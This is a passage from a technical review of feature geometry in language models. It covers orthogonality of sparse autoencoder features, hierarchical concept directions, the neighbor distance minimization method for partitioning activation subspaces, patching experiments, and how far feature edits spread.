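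The learned biases and gains also came close to the values that would compensate for average interference. The mean discrepancy was 0.03–0.06 for TopK and BatchTopK, and 0.11–0.15 for the other two types. This supports the explanation, although Costa and Tolooshams note that their results don't single out one mechanism.

The SAEs with the most clearly orthogonal co-active features were also the least accurate at reconstructing activations. These tied SAEs, which had no bias or gain, left 10.0–12.6% of the variance unexplained, depending on the type, compared with 8.3–8.8% for SAEs with separate encoders.

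Costa and Tolooshams also examined SAEs that other researchers had trained for SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. These SAEs have separate encoders, and some were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the layer that Li and colleagues studied. The SAEBench SAEs showed similar patterns, and generally even more effective interference than the SAEs that Costa and Tolooshams had trained with separate encoders. Features that are often active at the same token can therefore have overlapping directions in an ordinary SAE, so the difference between passages and single tokens is not enough to explain why SAE dictionaries differ from the toy models.

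### The dictionary's angles and the model's

The Pythia SAEs all describe the same layer of the same model. If changing only the encoder can turn right angles into positive overlaps, the angle between two SAE features does not measure the angle between two features of the model. Orthogonal or overlapping co-active features in an SAE would therefore be only weak evidence for or against claim (1). Orthogonality would be especially weak evidence if the SAE's training explicitly penalized overlap, as some methods do.

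The feature directions also vary between training runs. Costa and Tolooshams trained each type of SAE three times with different random seeds, then matched each feature to the closest one in another run. The average cosine of the best match was 0.71 for JumpReLU and 0.43 for Matryoshka. Random dictionaries of this size would give about 0.14, so the runs found related directions. But only 25% of JumpReLU features and 3% of Matryoshka features had a match with a cosine above 0.9.

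SAEs can also divide the same content in different ways. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones with similar directions. A specific feature may also absorb part of a more general one, so that a feature for "snake" contains some of the direction for "starts with S". Both produce overlap that depends on the dictionary. Costa and Tolooshams point out that effective interference changes when features split or absorb each other and doesn't describe interactions between the true features.

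Patterns across many features are more dependable than the angle between any two features. Overlap and interference followed a similar overall course during training across seeds, even though the dictionaries differed. The lobes that Li and colleagues found are also a pattern across thousands of features, but they come from a single SAE. Repeating the clustering with several SAE types and seeds would show whether the lobes are a property of the model or of that SAE.

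### Groups of SAE features that share a subspace

A group of SAE features may also span a subspace that is more stable across SAEs than the individual directions are. If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, one SAE might place seven directions around it and another twelve, but both sets would span the same plane.

Engels and colleagues defined irreducible multi-dimensional features and found examples of them. Li and colleagues describe these examples as cases where several SAE features appear to reconstruct one multi-dimensional feature together. Known examples include circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) presents the finding as complicating the view that every concept corresponds to a single direction.

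Such a circle looks like the arrangement in claim (2), where each mutually exclusive group has its own subspace. Seven evenly spaced days have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours and −0.90 with the days furthest away, both much larger in magnitude than chance would produce. Days of the week also illustrate the two kinds of co-occurrence, since they often appear in the same passage but a single token usually names only one.

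The circle alone doesn't show that the plane is separate from all other features. That would require evidence that the plane captures less of the other features than a random plane would, which is 2/768, or 0.26%, in Pythia-160M. A dictionary of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions has about 21 features per dimension, or 43 per plane. If only the seven days used their plane, the remaining features would have to crowd slightly more into the other dimensions. In a model short of dimensions, features that rarely appear alongside days of the week might therefore use the same plane, as some groups did in the toy experiments of Huang and Hahn.

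### Orthogonal concepts in the output vocabulary

The unembedding matrix contains one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation. Since these vectors are part of the model, one can study their directions without relying on a separately trained dictionary such as an SAE.

The angles between feature directions depend on the choice of inner product, as with any embedding. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that the ordinary dot product nevertheless seems to reflect meaning. To investigate why, they used a simplified model of next-token prediction in which each token is a combination of on-off concepts.

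A concept's direction is the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, statistically unrelated concepts get orthogonal directions. In their simulations, however, directions tended to be nearly orthogonal even when the concepts depended on each other. They suggest that training makes the directions very long to predict probabilities close to zero, while the dot products between directions for different concepts must stay moderate. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, so it becomes small.

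The simulations were mild tests. They used three to seven concepts and the same number of dimensions, so there was no superposition, and the dependencies were limited because every conditional probability lay between 0.3 and 0.7. But the result is still a reason not to infer too much from orthogonality in a large model. Jiang and colleagues found that the directions of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, were almost orthogonal to each other. This could happen whether or not the concepts occur together.

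### Hierarchies of concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) argue that when one concept contains another, as "animal" contains "bird", the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. They also argue that alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simplex, which generalizes triangles and tetrahedra to any number of dimensions. They tested this in Gemma, and later in LLaMA-3, using 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations.

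The argument is that moving an activation from "bird" towards "fish" should change which kind of animal the model is likely to name, but not whether it names an animal. The directions that distinguish kinds of animal should therefore be orthogonal to the direction for animals in general.

"Bird" and "animal" are not orthogonal in this account, because the vector for "bird" contains the whole vector for "animal". The account therefore differs from claim (1), although every bird is also an animal. It is closer to claim (2), because the alternatives at each branching point vary in a subspace orthogonal to the parent concept.

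*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that these shapes appear practically everywhere, including in places where they should not. Any four points form a simplex (a tetrahedron) unless they lie in one plane, and four random vectors in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B would practically never do so. Finding a simplex is therefore no evidence that a model treats the four concepts as alternatives. A regular simplex, whose corners are all equally far apart, would be more specific evidence, but it may still have a general cause. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* notes that classification networks tend to move their categories towards the corners of a simplex in the final layer, and that researchers have extended this result to next-token prediction.

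The right angles between a parent and its refinement can also arise without any hierarchy. Suppose the words "animal", "bird" and "fish" have unrelated vectors a, b and f, which are exactly orthogonal and have length 1. Let the concept vector for animals be the average of all three, p = (a + b + f)/3, and let b be the concept vector for birds. Then

(b − p)·p = b·p − p·p = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The refinement b − p is exactly orthogonal to the parent p, even though the word vectors contain no information about animals. They are orthogonal because the average p includes b. If p is instead the average of three other unrelated words, the cosine between b − p and p is −0.5. A comparison with wrongly assigned parents would therefore seem to strongly support the theory even if the word vectors were random.

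Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimator than a plain average, and they estimate each concept from a separate random sample of 70% of the words below it. Using separate samples reduces the effect but does not remove it. If the word vectors were random and the parent had four times as many words as the child, plain averages of such samples would give a cosine of about −0.16 for true parents and −0.45 for wrong ones.

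### Hierarchies from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that the hierarchy comes from the statistics of text and needs no special mechanism. They start with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on which words appear near it. The dot products of these vectors approximate a table whose entry for words i and j is

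(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities. The entry is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict.

They found that this quantity falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve is 1.967·e^(−1.235·s), where s is the number of steps. This gives a cosine of 0.29 between the vectors for "animal" and "bird", which are one step apart, and 0.08 between those for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart.

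With these values, the plain average of "animal", "bird" and "fish" gives a cosine of −0.04 between the parent and the refinement. Nava and Wyart report a consistent result using the test of Park and colleagues. Their theoretical vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors were both close to orthogonal, though the theoretical ones were not exactly orthogonal even without noise. Unrelated words gave exactly 0 in the same calculation, so a value near zero doesn't show whether the words form a hierarchy.

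The main prediction is that if co-occurrence depends only on distance in a symmetrical tree, the directions of greatest variation among the word vectors should separate the tree's branches in order from coarse to fine. In the tree of organisms, the first direction has the same sign for every word, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

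Nava and Wyart tested this on many trees of 15 words each. For each tree, they measured how well the leading k directions in the data matched the k directions that the theory predicted. Random directions would score k/15. Both word2vec and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B scored well above this and above a baseline with shuffled words. Gemma's results were similar with and without whitening, a rescaling that gives the vocabulary equal variance in all directions, so the finding does not depend on that choice of inner product.

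The directions of greatest variation line up with plants versus animals and birds versus fish, which is evidence for orthogonal directions with a coherent meaning in a real language model. Their orthogonality is unsurprising, since directions of greatest variation are always orthogonal to each other.

Nava and Wyart's theory also explains the separation differently from the toy models, in which the autoencoder separates features because overlap would cause errors. In the theory, the direction from "fish" to "bird" is orthogonal to the direction from plants to animals because birds and fish co-occur with plants to the same degree. If fish appeared near plants in text more often than birds did, the two directions would no longer be exactly orthogonal, regardless of how much interference this caused.

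The theory also predicts positive overlap between words that appear near each other, which is the opposite of claim (1) if we treat the words as features that occur together. But a model outputs only one next token at a time, so "bird" and "fish" are alternatives in its output even when they appear in the same passage. The unembedding vectors therefore provide little evidence about features that are active in the same activation vector.

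Nava and Wyart exclude words with more than one meaning and take all of their trees from WordNet. They confirm that Gemma's vocabulary contains a structure they already knew, but finding such directions without a labelled tree would still require another method.

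## Finding subspaces in language models and patching them

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which found the two exclusive groups in Huang and Hahn's toy autoencoder, uses a large sample of unlabeled activations to divide the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces. Language models have no known subspaces to compare these with, so Huang and Hahn tested them by subspace patching.

### From nearest neighbours to a partition

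NDM learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing lengths or angles, and a list of block sizes. It works as follows:

1. Multiply every activation by R and cut the resulting coordinates into blocks, which are small and equal in size at first.
2. For each activation and each block, find the nearest other activation, using only the coordinates in that block to measure distance.
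3. Adjust R by gradient descent so that these distances shrink, and repeat.
4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which measures how much the value of one tells about the value of the other. Merge the pairs above a threshold and continue until there are none left.

In the earlier example with a plane and a line, the correct cut puts the points in the plane on three rays. With 1,000 points and rays of length 1, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.0015. If a wrong cut scatters the points over an area of 1, the average is about 0.016.

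The merging step is necessary because an exclusive group may need more dimensions than a starting block has. If two blocks each hold part of the same group, they both depend on which feature is active, so their mutual information is high. In a toy network with four groups, mutual information divided by the blocks' total dimension was 0.55 and 0.49 for the two pairs that held parts of the same group, and below 0.03 for every other pair.

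Huang and Hahn also give a justification that doesn't depend on exclusive groups. The total correlation of S blocks is

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a variable is. C is zero when the blocks are independent. Rotation doesn't change the last term, the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropy of the individual blocks lowers C. Points with close neighbours have low entropy, so NDM should make the blocks more independent. The link is only approximate, because the usual estimate of entropy uses the logarithm of the distance and NDM uses the distance itself. In preliminary experiments, adding the logarithm did not help.

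In the toy autoencoder with two groups of 20 features, the search began with six two-dimensional blocks and ended with two six-dimensional ones, each depending almost entirely on one group. With 160 or 400 features, R sometimes got stuck in a poor solution, and the final partition was close to correct but not exact. Huang and Hahn ran these tests only on networks with a clear orthogonal structure, so the tests don't show what NDM would return without one.

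### Known information in GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn learned a separate partition of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream for each of four layers. Each search started with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions and ended with 11 to 13 blocks.

They tested these partitions on two tasks for which other researchers had already traced the circuit, the set of model components that performs the task. In the first, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit, which Wang and colleagues described in 2022, detects the repeated name and passes on both the name and its position, so that later attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, ignore that name. In the second task, which Hanna and colleagues studied in 2023, the model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number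 above 32.

Huang and Hahn patched one block at a time, replacing its coordinates with their values from an altered prompt, such as one with the first two names swapped. If only one block carries the position of the repeated name, only replacing that block should change the answer. They patched each piece of information after the circuit had finished writing it and before the circuit used it.

They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

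G = Σᵢ,ⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is the effect of patching block i, and S is the number of blocks. If ten blocks share the effect equally, G is 0. If five of the ten share it, G is 0.5, and if one carries all of it, G is 0.9. Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. A very large block could carry most of an effect simply because it contains most of the space, so they also calculated G after dividing each effect by the block's dimension, and again after dividing by its variance. Averaging the three versions gives:

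| Information | Layer | NDM | Clusters of SAE features | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Position of the repeated name | 6 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Position of the repeated name | 8 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| The repeated name | 8 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Last two digits of the starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

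The best partition based on principal component analysis averaged 0.38. For the SAE comparison, Huang and Hahn adapted the clustering method of Engels and colleagues. They went through the clusters one by one and assigned each its main directions, leaving out any already assigned to an earlier cluster.

NDM did worst at layer 8. Without dividing by dimension or variance, its coefficient was 0.50 for the repeated name and 0.63 for the name's position, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for the SAE clusters. Dividing by variance lowered the coefficient for position to 0.38. At layer 4, however, information about the previous token was almost entirely in one block. Patching that block changed the difference between the two names' scores by 3.60, while patching any other block changed it by at most 0.03.

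With a coefficient of 0.7, there can still be sizeable effects outside the main block. In the year task, patching one 64-dimensional block reduced the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points. The separate effects of patching the other twelve blocks added up to a reduction of 15.3 points, about a third of the total.

The average of 0.71 is also somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn chose the settings by their score on these same tests. Across the 24 combinations in their main search, the average ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, with a median of 0.63. Their SAE figure is also the best of several. With the best settings, activations from the MiniPile text collection gave 0.71, while activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, gave 0.61. All of these scores are still far above that of a random rotation, so NDM must be finding some real structure in the activations.

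### Stored knowledge and knowledge from the context

The Gini coefficient shows whether one piece of information is concentrated in a block, but the same block might also carry other information. Huang and Hahn used two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B from Alibaba and Gemma-2-2B, to test whether a patch affects only the information it targets.

Their prompts contained a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and ended with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in" for the model to complete. The model can copy "Literature" from the context or answer "Physics" from the knowledge in its weights. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name still lets the model copy, but it has no stored knowledge about that name. Replacing only the first mention lets the model use its knowledge about Planck, but the false statement is now about someone else.

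Qwen's residual stream has 1,536 dimensions. Without patching, the model gave the context answer about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional block with activations from the prompts where both names were invented raised this to 100%, the same as patching the whole space. Patching the same block with activations from the other altered prompts did not change the rate of stored-knowledge answers. Patching another block, of 64 dimensions, had an effect only with activations from those other prompts. This is close to the double dissociation that Saha and colleagues use as their standard for modularity.

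Gemma also had blocks with a strong effect for one kind of altered prompt and a negligible effect for the other. In partitions from random rotations or principal component analysis, blocks that mattered for one kind usually mattered for both. The averages cover 552 Nobel laureates for Qwen and 719 for Gemma.

Huang and Hahn claim only that the blocks mediate the two kinds of knowledge, not that they store them. Nobody has traced the circuits for this task in either model. The 64-dimensional block might hold the person's name, which the model needs to look up the earlier statement, or just a signal that the name has appeared before. The experiment also covers only one kind of fact and one layer in each model, chosen after preliminary patching.

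The contents of two blocks in Qwen suggest that the blocks have different roles, which the prompts were not designed to reveal. The 256-dimensional block seems to hold knowledge about the name at the current position. Another block, which also affected answers from stored knowledge, seems to hold knowledge about the last person the model recognised. After the first name "Kenneth", for example, this second block still contained the previous laureate's field, presumably because "Kenneth" alone does not identify anyone. Huang and Hahn offer this account of the two blocks as a hypothesis that needs more rigorous tests.

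### What the search builds in

Because R is an orthogonal matrix, NDM always returns orthogonal blocks, even if the model's own parts are not orthogonal. Evidence that those parts are orthogonal therefore has to come from what the blocks contain and how they behave, not from the partition itself.

Low mutual information between subspaces does not guarantee that each one holds a separate variable either. Suppose a model stores two independent variables a and b along directions 60 degrees apart, so that the activation is h = a·u + b·v. If a and b are normally distributed with equal variance, splitting the plane along u + v and u − v gives two coordinates proportional to a + b and a − b. These coordinates are independent, so their mutual information is zero, but each mixes the two variables, and editing either one would change both a and b. The agents in the feedback experiments of Ehrlich and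 colleagues had overlapping subspaces of this kind.

Huang and Hahn found that cutting Qwen's original coordinates into blocks, without any rotation, already gave many nearly independent blocks. But when patching one of these blocks affected one of the two kinds of knowledge, it tended to affect the other too. NDM produced blocks with more selective effects, which supports the method. Because statistically separate blocks may not be functionally separate, the patching results are needed as well as the mutual information.

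The sizes and number of the blocks depend partly on the settings. In GPT-2 Small, every block has a multiple of 32 dimensions. The plane for the days of the week would be a small part of such a block, and so would a variable with few values, such as sentiment. Huang and Hahn expect the model to use such small subspaces and suggest looking for finer partitions. At layer 9, different settings gave between 5 and 19 blocks, so the search does not single out one number of blocks as natural.

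To find out what a block contains, Huang and Hahn took its value at one token and searched about 1.2 million stored activations for similar values in the same block. They then looked for what the matching texts had in common. They give these labels for layer 4:

| Content | Blocks | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| The last few tokens | 5 | 512 |
| Repetition in the context | 1 | 64 |
| The previous token | 1 | 64 |
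| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic | 1 | 32 |
| No clear conclusion | 2 | 64 |

The labels for the previous token, position and topic are short and apply across many inputs, as a coherent module requires. Two thirds of the space is harder to divide by content because it belongs to five blocks with nearly the same label. One of these blocks contains more precise information about the current token and another covers slightly more of the preceding text, but the five are not clearly different variables.

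The meaning of the repetition block also depends on the input. The block indicates repetition when a fairly rare token has appeared several times, and otherwise it mostly identifies the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the model may overwrite a default value when there is repetition to encode, or that the search failed to separate two subspaces. In either case, an auditor could not rely on a single label for the block across all inputs.

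Of the blocks patched at layer 8 at the position of the repeated name, a 32-dimensional one had the largest effect, but its content was hard to interpret. Nearly all activations in it point in a similar direction and differ mainly in length, and they are especially long at the end-of-text token. The block may belong to a more general mechanism, such as a signal to ignore part of the context.

### Effects through dormant pathways

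One weakness of patching is that it can change the output through a subspace that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network whose three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with x but does not affect the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though it would affect the output if it changed. The output therefore normally depends on x only through the third unit.

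Patching the direction halfway between the first two units gives the same output as patching the third unit, even though it leaves the third unit unchanged. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch activates the dormant second unit because the disconnected first unit has different values for the two inputs.

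Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with the repeated name. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output in a chosen way when patched. They searched for the name's position in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the hidden neurons of that layer's MLP, the layer of neurons that follows attention. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

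The 3,072 hidden neurons write into 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the space of neuron activations has no effect on the output. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average, and a negative value means the patch strengthened the preference for the correct name.

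| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the patch left out the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation had no such effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Larger subspaces do not avoid the problem, since Makelov and colleagues also saw it with 100-dimensional subspaces of the MLP. They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

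Researchers disagree about how to describe these cases. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The toy network gives some support to the first objection because, as Makelov and colleagues themselves point out, its hidden layer can be rotated so that the supposedly illusory direction replaces the third unit. They argue that the language-model examples are different because such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

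In an appendix, Huang and Hahn give three reasons why the warning should not undermine their results. First, NDM selects blocks for their independence rather than for a large patching effect. In the three-unit network, splitting the plane of the first two units along its diagonals would give two blocks that both vary with x and so have very high mutual information. NDM would instead separate the unit that varies from the one that stays constant. Second, they patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Third, they checked what the blocks contained.

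The argument from independence is convincing when two blocks are independent, because combining one block's value from one input with the other's value from another input gives an activation that could occur normally. But NDM reduces the mutual information between blocks without removing it, and blocks that remain dependent could still produce unusual combinations. Checking a block's contents helps least for the layer 8 block that had the largest effect on position, because it has no clear interpretation. One could also apply the test of Makelov and colleagues to the NDM blocks, by removing the part of a block that the relevant later heads do not read and checking whether the patch still works.

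### Blocks that may overlap

Methods can search for groups of directions without assuming that the groups are orthogonal. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which resemble SAEs but treat a small block of directions as the basic unit. Two of the three versions use a block only if its values are among the largest for that input. The third shrinks all blocks and sets the weak ones to zero. An active block can take any value within its subspace, so one block can represent a whole circle or curved surface.

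One version makes the directions within a block orthogonal, but no version requires different blocks to be orthogonal to each other, which allows for many more blocks. For example, 768 dimensions have room for only 192 orthogonal blocks of four dimensions, while a dictionary of 32,768 directions contains 8,192 blocks of four. Fel and colleagues expect on theoretical grounds that blocks active on the same input overlap little, because overlap would cause interference. This resembles the local almost-orthogonal basis of Elhage and colleagues, with subspaces in place of single directions. Fel and colleagues did not measure the angles between blocks in trained models.

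NDM gives each block its own permanent dimensions, which suits variables that nearly always have a value. A block-sparse featurizer lets blocks share dimensions and be absent from most inputs, so it may find variables that a partition like NDM's misses.

Fel and colleagues tested their method on artificial data. Each data point was the sum of a few points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres, and the shapes were placed in the space at random. The three versions of the method recovered each shape's contribution with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, where the best possible score was 0.99. An ordinary SAE reached about 0.53 because it split the shapes among several features.

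In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the average block used about three dimensions, though the method allowed up to 16. In the older image classifier InceptionV1, one block covered curves of every orientation, while individual neurons and SAE features each responded to a narrow range. If variables in language models were as small, a 32-dimensional NDM block could hold about ten. But all of this evidence on trained networks comes from vision models, and Fel and colleagues suspect that their assumptions would not fit language if the method were applied to it directly.

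### Do the weights follow the partition?

NDM uses only activations, so it does not show whether attention heads and MLPs tend to read from and write to particular blocks, as they should if the blocks are parts of the computation. Huang and Hahn propose examining the weights for this pattern and building circuits out of subspaces as future work.

The clearest evidence from weights in these patching experiments concerns the direction for the name's position. Makelov and colleagues examined the three attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the correct name to the output. Each head's query weights, which help determine which positions it attends to, read from a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, so together the three heads read from 192 of its 768 dimensions. The position direction had 91% of its length in this combined subspace, compared with about 50% for a random direction.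 They also found that the heads that supply the position signal write along this direction. The components that write the variable and those that read it therefore use roughly the same direction, as one would expect if it really carries the signal.

This does not show that the heads follow a partition, because the 192 dimensions could consist of a few complete blocks or a small part of every block. Makelov and colleagues also report that the query weights of all the heads in the last three layers together span the entire residual stream. Every direction therefore affects the queries of at least one of these heads, but each head could still specialise in a few blocks.

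One could test this by calculating how much of each head's reading weight falls in each block. If the weights were unrelated to the partition, a 64-dimensional block would receive about 8% on average. Much higher shares in a few blocks per head would support the partition. A head that reads from two blocks would not count against it, since a computation may need both the previous token and the position. The same calculation works for the input weights of MLP neurons, and applying it to output weights would show which blocks each component writes to.

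Another approach is to look for separate parts in the weights themselves. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) calculate how changing each weight would move the output for one input towards or away from the output for another. They then look for directions in weight space, which they call subnetworks, such that a few account for the result on any pair of inputs.

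Chrisman and colleagues tested the method on a toy autoencoder with five features in two hidden dimensions. It found five subnetworks, each of which encoded and decoded one feature, even though five features cannot all have orthogonal subspaces in two dimensions. Changing the weights along one subnetwork mainly affected the output for its feature, with small effects on features whose directions overlapped with it. The reconstruction error was 19%, which they relate to interference between features.

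Chrisman and colleagues also doubt that real networks' circuits are orthogonal in weight space, because orthogonality would limit how many circuits a network could contain. Their results on a real transformer are preliminary. If they are right, a language model's mechanisms could overlap in the weights for the same reason that features overlap in the activations. Partitioning the residual stream would then separate some of the variables that those mechanisms use, but not the mechanisms themselves.

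## What the subspaces offer for auditing and editing

A partition of the residual stream could be useful even if it separated variables but not the mechanisms that use them. An auditor could read one variable at a time, and an editor could change one variable without affecting a linear read-out of the others. How well this works in practice depends on what else is in the same subspace and on what later layers do with the edited activation.

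### Reading one variable at a time

Suppose one block holds the identity of the previous token and another holds the subject of the sentence. An auditor who projects the activation onto the first block gets only the previous token, whatever other features are active.

Orthogonality between features within a co-occurring set helps less, because it only prevents those features from interfering with each other. It is the basis of what Elhage and colleagues call a "local nonsuperposition" assumption, which would let an analyst apply PCA to inputs where only one set is active.

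For example, suppose an analyst collects activations from animal pictures. If the animal features have orthogonal directions of length 1 and their strengths vary independently, the covariance matrix of the activations is

Σᵢ Var(xᵢ) wᵢwᵢᵀ

PCA finds the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the feature directions if every feature has a different variance. But in the toy data of Elhage and colleagues, all active features have the same variance, 1/12, so PCA could return any rotation of the true directions. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, would be a better choice there.

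Even a small overlap between two features can move the first principal component well away from the stronger feature if their variances are similar. If the features have a cosine of 0.1 and variances of 1 and 0.9, the first principal component lies 28 degrees from the direction of the stronger feature. With variances of 1 and 0.25, the angle is only 2 degrees.

A feature from outside the set is a bigger problem for an auditor. In the network that stored two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the animal features span the whole space, so the analyst would read a window in an animal picture as some mixture of fur, ears and eyes. The assumption is better suited to exploring a familiar kind of input than to searching for unexpected features.

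### How far an edit spreads

Adding a vector of length 8 along one feature's direction shifts the read-out of any other feature by 8 times the cosine between the two features' directions. If a feature in another group has a cosine of 0.1 with the edited direction, its read-out shifts by 0.8. If that feature normally has a strength of about 1 when present, the shift would make it look almost present when it is absent. If the two groups have exactly orthogonal subspaces, the shift is 0.

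Separation does not reduce the total effect of an edit, though. If n features of length 1 cover d dimensions evenly, an edit of length 8 in any direction shifts the features by amounts whose squares add up to 64·n/d. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the typical shift in the other features is about 0.28. If the same features form twelve orthogonal blocks of 64 dimensions, each covered evenly, the other features in the edited block typically shift by about 0.98, while features in the other eleven blocks do not shift.

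Removing a direction has a similar cost within a block. Deleting the part of an activation that lies along one feature's direction leaves a sibling with a share 1 − c² of its own signal, where c is the cosine between the two. For evenly spaced features in a line or plane, this gives:

| Arrangement | Share of signal left in the siblings |
|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 0 |
| Triangle | 0.75 for both |
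| Pentagon | 0.90 for two, 0.35 for two |
| Seven days on a circle | 0.95 for two, 0.61 for two, 0.19 for two |

An editor who deletes the direction for Monday would also remove about four fifths of the signal for Thursday and Friday. An orthogonal block protects other variables from an edit, but not other values of the same variable.

Editing only when the unwanted value is present avoids much of this damage. If the values exclude each other, the other values are inactive on those inputs. Detecting the unwanted value requires reading the whole block, since a strong Tuesday and a weaker Monday can have the same component along the Monday direction while pointing at different angles in the plane. Subspace patching, which replaces the block's entire content, also treats the block as one variable with several possible values.

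### What later layers do with an edit

These calculations cover only linear read-outs of the edited activation. A transformer's later layers are not linear, so even a perfectly orthogonal edit can change how they process other variables.

Because of normalisation, editing one variable can change another even when the two are orthogonal. Transformers rescale the activation before most of their computations, roughly by dividing it by its length. Suppose two variables lie on perpendicular axes and the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5. After rescaling, it is (0.6, 0.8). If an editor deletes the second variable, the activation becomes (3, 0), which rescales to (1, 0), so the first variable's rescaled value rises from 0.6 to 1.

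This effect is small when the edit is short compared with the activation. Adding a vector of length 8 at right angles to an activation of length 100, then rescaling, shrinks everything else by 0.3%. With an activation of length 10, the reduction is 22%.

Neurons can also combine variables from different blocks. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only when both are 1. The value of b then determines whether a has any effect through that neuron, and the model may need this interaction. So although geometry can guarantee that an edit to one block leaves a linear read-out of another block unchanged, only testing the output can show whether the edit's effect stays contained.

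### An SAE trained for isolated edits

The most direct test of whether orthogonal feature directions make edits cleaner comes from Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*. They fine-tuned a 65,536-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B on mathematics problems, adding a penalty on the squared dot products between feature directions. They then inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, so that all information in the residual stream had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the language model around it with the feature directions fixed.

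Their theoretical argument resembles the leakage calculation. In a simplified model with a linear read-out, raising feature j by δ adds a term to their upper bound on the output error that is proportional to

δ² Σₖ≠ⱼ (wₖ·wⱼ)²

Each term in the sum, multiplied by δ², is the square of the shift in another feature's read-out. For an edit of length δ = 8 and a cosine of 0.1, this squared shift is 0.64. The simplified model has no transformer layers between the edit and the output probabilities, so the bound does not cover the effects such layers would have.

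Miller and colleagues found 12 SAE features for male first names and chose 30 word problems about men. They switched off the feature for the name in the problem, switched on the feature for another name, and let the model write its solution. They tested every pair of names on every problem, for a total of 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of solutions, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in both conditions.

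A higher rate of inserted names shows that the edit worked more often, which is not the same as showing that it disturbed less. The evidence on side effects is weaker. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly between the penalties, but a different name should not change the answer to an arithmetic problem, as Miller and colleagues themselves acknowledge. They also compared each solution with the one that the same model wrote before the edit:

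| Penalty | Share of the original solution kept, in order | Difference in SAE features used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

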